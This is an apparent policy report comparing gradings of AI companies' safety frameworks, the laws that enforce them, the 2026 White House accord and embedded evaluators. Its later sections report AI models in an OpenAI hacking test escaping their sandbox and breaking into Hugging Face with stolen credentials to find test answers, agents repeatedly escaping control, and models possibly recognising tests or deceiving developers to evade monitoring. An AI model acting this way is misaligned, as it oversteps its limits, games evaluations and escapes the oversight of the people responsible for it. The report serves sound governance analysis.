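*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more thorough method when only four companies had published frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators.

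| Criterion | What graders ask | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Evidence from experiments or case studies |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Staff with the right skills |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Monitoring of the staff responsible |
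| Empowerment | Can the people who carry it out do their job? | Protection from interference by product teams |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clear wording |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? | Audits of how the company applies it |

Graders give each of the seven criteria a letter from A to F. A C means that a framework satisfies the core of a criterion but reflects slightly less effort than the stakes warrant. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because it would hide too much. They do not weight the criteria, although they doubt that all of them matter equally.

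They suggest three ways to collect the grades. In a survey, independent experts grade the frameworks separately. In a Delphi study, the experts then see one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and talk to key staff. The choice matters most when grading compliance and empowerment, since an expert with only the published framework can hardly tell whether a product team overrules the safety staff.

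### Company promises against the standards of aviation

Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks. The largest such grading was by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

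Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets nothing for a subject it does not mention and 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps. It scores lower for writing "we may" than "we will". The criteria fall into four parts (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance). Each part makes up a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

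Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four parts. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the general promise to stop.

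Holding AI companies to aviation's standards may seem unfair because aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve their scores a great deal by adopting promises that competitors have already made.

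The researchers point out a weakness in that calculation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five they regard as leading in capabilities. Such a company can make bigger promises because it is under less pressure to act on them. G42 came third with 24 per cent, partly because it promised yearly external audits and a formal risk committee.

### The AI Safety Index

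The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied.

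Experts graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a company's safety framework makes up a sixth of its overall grade. On the American scale that the institute uses, a B- starts at 2.7 points, a C+ at 2.3 and a C at 2.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C, although one passage in the index lists it as a C+.

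Five companies appear in both gradings:

| Company | SaferAI, framework | Safety Index, framework | Safety Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The other four companies in the index have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F in that domain, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, just below xAI, because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

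### Why Google DeepMind gets two different grades

SaferAI's researchers put Google DeepMind slightly behind Meta, while the institute's experts put it well ahead. Google's four scores from SaferAI were 22 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 27 for treating them and 12 for governance. Meta's were 23, 27, 20 and 15. The averages are

Google: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5

Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25

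Meta gained points by publishing concrete threat scenarios and promising in some detail to monitor released models. Google lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and for not identifying who makes decisions. But Meta's lead is so small that Google would be ahead by 21.8 to 21 if risk treatment counted double.

The institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and some of its evidence, but did their own scoring. They could read a newer version of Google's framework. They also criticised Google for having no clear decision-maker, but gave it credit for its security levels. They found Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. The grades were still close, with a C for Google and a C- for Meta.

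Most of Google's lead in the overall grade comes from areas other than the frameworks. On current harms, for example, Google got a C and Meta a D-, with one reviewer citing a jury's $375 million finding over children's safety. SaferAI's score is a better guide to what Google has promised in writing, because the index's overall grade also covers how Google's products have performed.

### Do graders reward length and disclosure?

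A common objection to rubrics is that a company can raise its grade by writing more. On a checklist like SaferAI's, adding a paragraph on a subject the framework had neglected can only help. Stelling and colleagues also concede that they check whether a framework describes a process but cannot tell whether the process is any good. A company could score well for clear thresholds that are set too high to catch a dangerous model.

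Graders have taken some precautions against rewarding companies for writing more. A 2024 SaferAI rating drew on all of a company's public documents, but the later study covered only frameworks, because big companies publish more of everything else. Alaga and colleagues want graders to reward commitments that are precise and as short as possible.

Google's revisions are a small example of how precision affects SaferAI's scores. In the third version of its framework, Google replaced a threshold of roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", and the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's researchers lowered Google's scores on the relevant criteria. A company therefore cannot do well merely by mentioning every subject.

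In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C for their frameworks, and Google DeepMind and Meta each got a D+. All four had better grades a year later, but the institute reports that all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the later edition as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding.

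Several of these companies added useful material during that year, such as Anthropic's regular risk reports, and the institute has changed its panel at least slightly. The higher grades may be fair on balance, but they suggest that reviewers reward new detail more readily than they penalize a dropped promise. Because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check how much the promise to pause affected the grades.

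SaferAI's researchers have a better answer on disclosure. They chose practices that they think companies should make public, so for their purposes an undisclosed practice is a shortcoming. A company might object that a detailed promise exposes it to lawsuits, but the researchers reply that frameworks are meant to create this kind of accountability.

### Graders with aims of their own

The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Its index includes one indicator for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safe. A company can therefore lose marks solely for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

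The possible effect is small, however, because these are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, and getting an A instead of an F on both would raise it by about 0.13 points. Google leads Meta by 0.69 points, so the two indicators could not have changed that order. But they could have put Z.ai, which answered the survey, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, since only 0.01 points separate them.

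The choice of domains matters more. The institute grades existential safety as a separate domain, and acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not address it explicitly. No company scored above a D+ in that domain. Without it, Anthropic would have about 2.9 points and a B-, but the top four would stay in the same order. The institute's aims therefore affect the industry's overall grades much more than the companies' ranking.

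In its defence, the institute chose its panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, and it published more than 80 pages of evidence. SaferAI has a different kind of conflict, because it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish a score, a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A sceptic can therefore check G42's scores one by one, which is not possible with the confidential grades behind the index.

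### Checking promises against conduct

Wang and colleagues did the most systematic check on whether companies keep their word, looking at the promises companies made to the White House in July 2023. They took all 30 indicators directly from the text of the promises and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published. Two researchers scored each company independently.

The two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, but random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, since about half of all scores were passes. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children". Meta got the point for that one because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

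The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, or 23 per cent if Palantir gets the full marks that one table in the study gives it. Their next-lowest averages were 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35 per cent for both adversarial testing and work on society's greatest challenges. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

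The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated content, partly because companies whose models make no pictures or sound passed automatically. The eight companies whose models do make them averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise their products.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The members may be more conscientious, but they are also large developers, and the promises suit their business better. Some of the other companies, for example, have few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments differ by type of company and require each company to report what it has done.

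Nobody has checked the twelve safety frameworks as thoroughly, but individual cases have been examined. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month later, omitted these thresholds.

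The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps in 2026. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine companies had measured the uplift from its current flagship model in a trial with human participants. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) had already described a persistent gap between frameworks and practice across the industry.

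### What silence proves

When a company scores zero for lack of public evidence, how much that reveals depends on whether it would have disclosed the practice. Let *p* be the chance that a company has a certain practice, before anyone looks for evidence, and let *d* be the chance that it would disclose the practice if it had it. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the practice exists anyway is

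p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance (*p*) that a company has a given practice. A reward scheme for reporting flaws is useless unless people know about it, so the chance that a company with one would disclose it (*d*) might be 90 per cent. If the company discloses nothing, the chance that it has a scheme falls to 9 per cent. For the protection of weights, *d* might be only 30 per cent, so a company that discloses nothing still has a 41 per cent chance of having the protection. These figures are invented, but they show why the eight companies that scored zero for reward schemes have less of an excuse than the eleven that scored zero for security.

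The institute deals with the same problem by leaving out much of what it cannot see. For example, it does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This avoids unfair zeros, but a company with terrible security can get the same grade as one with excellent security.

The survey fills some gaps, but the institute has to assume that companies' answers are true. Grades based on public evidence can be too low for a company with good practices that publishes little, and too high for one with impressive promises but poor practices. Stelling and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell such companies apart without independent auditing.

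### Does following a framework reduce risk?

None of these graders has measured whether a framework makes a catastrophe less likely. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between typical and best practice could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". A reviewer for the July 2025 index complained that the reasoning linking a company's tests to the risk "is usually absent".

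The 2026 index grades current harms separately from frameworks, which allows a rough comparison. Anthropic has the best grade in both domains, and Mistral has an F in both. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, got a C- for current harms, better than Meta and xAI, which do. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a reviewer who admires a company may grade it higher in both domains. Most of the current harms, such as unsafe answers on standard tests or suicides linked to chatbots, are quite different from the catastrophes that the frameworks are meant to prevent.

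Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen would be a poor way to judge company frameworks. Suppose that each of nine companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year without a good framework, and a 0.5 per cent chance with one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^90, or 40 per cent, if no company has a good framework, and 0.995^90, or 64 per cent, if all of them do, so ten such years would be only slight evidence that the frameworks had worked.

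Better evidence has to come from the steps between a framework and its effect on risk. Alaga and colleagues want graders to look for a causal chain from each part of a framework to lower risk, and for experiments or case studies that support it. For a rule about biological weapons, the chain might be that the company's tests detect a dangerous model, the result triggers a filter, the filter stops most novices, and those novices do not switch to another model.

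Researchers can test some of these links now. Anthropic's bioweapons trial with Claude Opus 4, for example, could have measured how much of the model's help its safeguards remove by adding a group that used the model with them on. Government testers have attacked Anthropic's filters, which shows how the filters fail but not how often real attackers succeed. Hardly anyone has studied whether a person refused by one model gets the same help from another, which matters for every company that bases its rules on what its rivals do.

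A company's own records could also show whether its framework changes decisions. Useful records would show how often a test result delayed a release, which safeguards failed in use, and what the company would have done without the framework. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that its framework changes decisions, because no written threshold required the cancellation. Alaga and colleagues also suggest stress tests, in which a company checks whether its framework would have protected against each of a list of worst cases. Most of these records are confidential, so only auditors or evaluators with inside access could check them.

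## Laws that make companies publish and follow their frameworks

An outside grader can lower a company's marks for breaking a promise but cannot punish it. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for departing from their own published frameworks. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to test their most powerful models regardless of what they have promised, and one way they can comply is by following a voluntary code.

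### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stronger bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, but SB 53 includes neither, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic supported SB 53 and several industry groups opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

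The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it handles the risk from models that only its own staff use. Under the act, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The act does not set the thresholds itself or require any particular test.

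If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This duty was already in force when xAI dropped its honesty threshold in June 2026. Zhu found no stated reasons for the change, so xAI may have broken the law unless it gave them elsewhere.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces.

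A large developer can be liable for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements about its compliance, or not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case under the act.

### A skipped test, before and after

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier, is now large enough for SB 53 to apply. In its framework, Larkspur promises to test whether each new model can take over the practice network. A rival launches a new product, and Larkspur releases its own model without running the test.

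In 2025, graders could have marked Larkspur down and customers could have complained. California could have sued under its general law against misleading business practices, but it would have had to show that Larkspur's promise was likely to deceive people. Under SB 53, the state only has to show that Larkspur did not follow its framework. If Larkspur also claimed in its release report that it had run the test, that claim would be a separate violation.

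Larkspur could still legally skip the test if it removed that commitment from its framework before the release and published the change with a justification within 30 days. The public would learn of the change, but possibly after the model was already on sale.

Within six weeks of the act taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about good faith, but a court might now have to decide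 what a sentence in a company's safety policy means, and a company can defend itself more easily if its policy is loosely worded.

### The Hugging Face incident and the lawsuits

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger failure but did not trigger the act. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to these tests.

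According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. This description is slightly too narrow, because the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July test was designed to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could dispute whether the exclusion applies. OpenAI disclosed the incident without having to, and nobody knows how many similar incidents other companies have not disclosed.

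In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, with better protection against models that get around security controls at any stage of development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had previously opposed the law. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may want better safety, a competitive advantage or both, but the law does have a gap in this protection.

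Three lawsuits over the incident followed in San Francisco, none of which depends on SB 53's own penalties.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. LASST brought the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law. As a private group, it could not have sued under SB 53. The rule that OpenAI cannot blame the autonomy of its agents comes from section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a separate law that took effect on the same day as SB 53 (see the complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* links the suit to SB 53 and appears to be mistaken in attributing the rule to that law.

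LASST must also show that the incident harmed it. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. That injury is rather indirect, since the break-in was at another company. LASST's founder said he went ahead with the suit because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

On 12 November, four other non-profits, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over this and other incidents, also under the Unfair Competition Law.

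Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI four days later. Only Bonta can enforce SB 53, but he sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and says it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants a court order to end the danger, repayment of profits, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has.

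The choice of laws makes sense because a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. Bonta does not have to fit the incident into SB 53's definitions or show that OpenAI's published framework covered that test. All three suits are at an early stage. At the start of December, the oldest was less than ten weeks old.

### Europe's code and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties do not depend on what a company has promised, so Larkspur could not escape them by rewriting its framework.

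The act states these duties broadly, without specifying how many attempts a test should allow or what a risk assessment must contain. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its safety chapter asks each signatory to write a framework with measurable levels of risk, to decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The chapter also asks for independent outside evaluations in most cases. Companies have between two and fifteen days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

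Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the act either way. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties. A company that refuses to sign has to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The code is therefore closer to an accepted method of compliance than to the Seoul promises.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, though it remains subject to the same duties. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

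Mistral and IBM had not published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, but their signatures may be less progress than they seem. The safety chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, and it requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. The AI Office may therefore know far more about a company's framework than the public does. In California, companies must publish the framework itself, although they may redact it to protect trade secrets and security.

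Under the act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so it could not fine them for the first year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

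A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million, but a Californian fine of at most $1 million for a single violation.

### New York and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth.

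The act is stricter than California's SB 53 in two respects. It gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That office may be able to deal with some gaps itself, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to close a gap like the one in July.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers much more than frontier models and, for instance, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists additional duties to identify, assess and reduce risks from very large systems. These duties may apply to a system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. The ministry in charge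 is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

| Law | In force | Training threshold | What happens to the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 operations | The company publishes and follows it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 operations | The company publishes and follows it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
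| EU, AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10^25 operations | Signatories of the code send it to the AI Office | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026; most fines deferred | 10^26 operations, with two other criteria | No Seoul-style framework; the company must manage risks | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

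One objection to these laws is that if a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove the promise. SB 53 is especially open to this objection because it enforces whatever a company chose to write. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a company that kept a promise to run two.

Anthropic and xAI weakened their frameworks after the act took effect, Anthropic in February 2026 and xAI in June. But Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all loosened parts of theirs in the first half of 2025, before any such law was in force. Some may have expected regulation, but Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September 2025. Competition explains both the earlier and later changes, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for its own.

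The changes since January have also been mixed. Google added a lower tier of thresholds in April, and Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports.

The size of the fine also counts against the objection. For a company that earns at least $500 million a year, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the fine alone seems unlikely to make the company rewrite its safety policy. The larger legal risk comes from suits like Bonta's, which treat public assurances about safety as potentially misleading. That risk existed before SB 53 and would remain if California repealed the law.

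There is better evidence that companies try to keep their more ambitious promises outside what the law can enforce. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. This weakens the case that SB 53 caused the February changes, because Anthropic had already given the state a different text to enforce. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promises the public knows best.

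OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on ambiguous wording, so every company now has a reason to leave its wording ambiguous. This would be hard to detect by counting deleted promises, because the promises would still be there.

On this evidence, giving frameworks legal force has probably not caused most of the retreat, but SB 53 does little to stop it. Legislators could remove much of the incentive by requiring every large developer to run certain tests, as the EU does in broad terms, so that a company gains nothing by promising less than the minimum. They would then have to set that minimum, which California left to the companies.

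## The White House accord of September 2026 and evaluators inside companies

California can enforce the promises that companies write down, but Congress has passed no comparable national law. Instead, President Trump and six AI companies agreed on voluntary standards, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, the day a non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord, and Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media platform. It has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

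### Four layers of checks

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and make sure models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently done. Anthropic had reported four cases.

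In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company acts on them.

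The monitoring that was not running during the Hugging Face break-in belonged to the first layer, and a second-layer team would have been responsible for noticing the gap. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in, while executives pushed for faster testing. A board committee in direct contact with staff might have heard those concerns.

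How much the extra layers add depends on what each can see. Suppose that each of the first three layers misses one serious problem in five. If they work independently, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.008 of the problems, or one in 125. Now suppose that the later layers can read only the records that the first one produces, and that half of the problems it misses leave no record. The share that gets past all three is then

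0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.104

or about one in ten, which is 13 times as many. The board committee would not find these problems either, because it relies on reports from the other three.

### Weaker than Seoul on stopping, stricter on outsiders

The accord has no capability thresholds, deadlines, publication requirement or penalties. A company could take two years to appoint an auditor and keep every report private without breaking the accord.

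The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risk stayed above a threshold. The accord's signatories promised only to fix the problems they and their auditors identify, so a company could release a model while still working on the fix.

The accord is stricter than the Seoul text on outside checks. It calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, while the Seoul text calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But the accord's auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and the company still decides how much risk they should allow. The auditor could therefore confirm that a control triggers at the risk level the company chose without assessing whether that level is too high.

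### A start, or a substitute for law?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies have to build technology for both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. A disaster at one company would hurt the others, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. Trump also said that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. If he is right, the third layer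 would be hard to carry out too.

Critics complain that the accord takes the place of enforceable rules. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the developers' race, whose costs the public bears. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the same occasion that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

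Critics also have political grounds for suspicion. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. With this public concern and midterm elections five weeks away, the government could clearly benefit from a signing ceremony.

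The accord repealed no laws, though. The Californian and European laws still apply to the signatories, and Congress was at an impasse before the meeting. The critics have a stronger case if they mean that the accord makes a federal law less urgent for politicians already reluctant to pass one. The signatories could address that concern by setting a date for their first common standard, or for asking Congress to adopt the four layers.

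Trump said that day that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any members or describe its powers. The board would meet much of the critics' objection if it could demand documents, but not if it could only give advice.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

The accord's third layer resembles earlier promises by Anthropic and OpenAI. In an essay earlier in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, 17 days before the accord.

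Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives four reasons why tests just before release are not enough. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught the problem. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo tests whether models covertly work against their developers. It has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it had been preparing to do embedded evaluation, but the Hugging Face example is still convincing.

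Companies have their own reason to let evaluators in. Anthropic cannot publish all of its safety evidence, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can look at this evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment, a place to work, and roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other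 evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic mentions both Amodei's pledge and the accord in its announcement, but the accord cannot have led to the collaboration, because METR had been working at the company since 12 August.

That work led to METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. It drew on about fifteen interviews with staff and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

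METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. An outsider with only public scores could have attempted the first part of this analysis, but not the interviews or the comparison with internal data.

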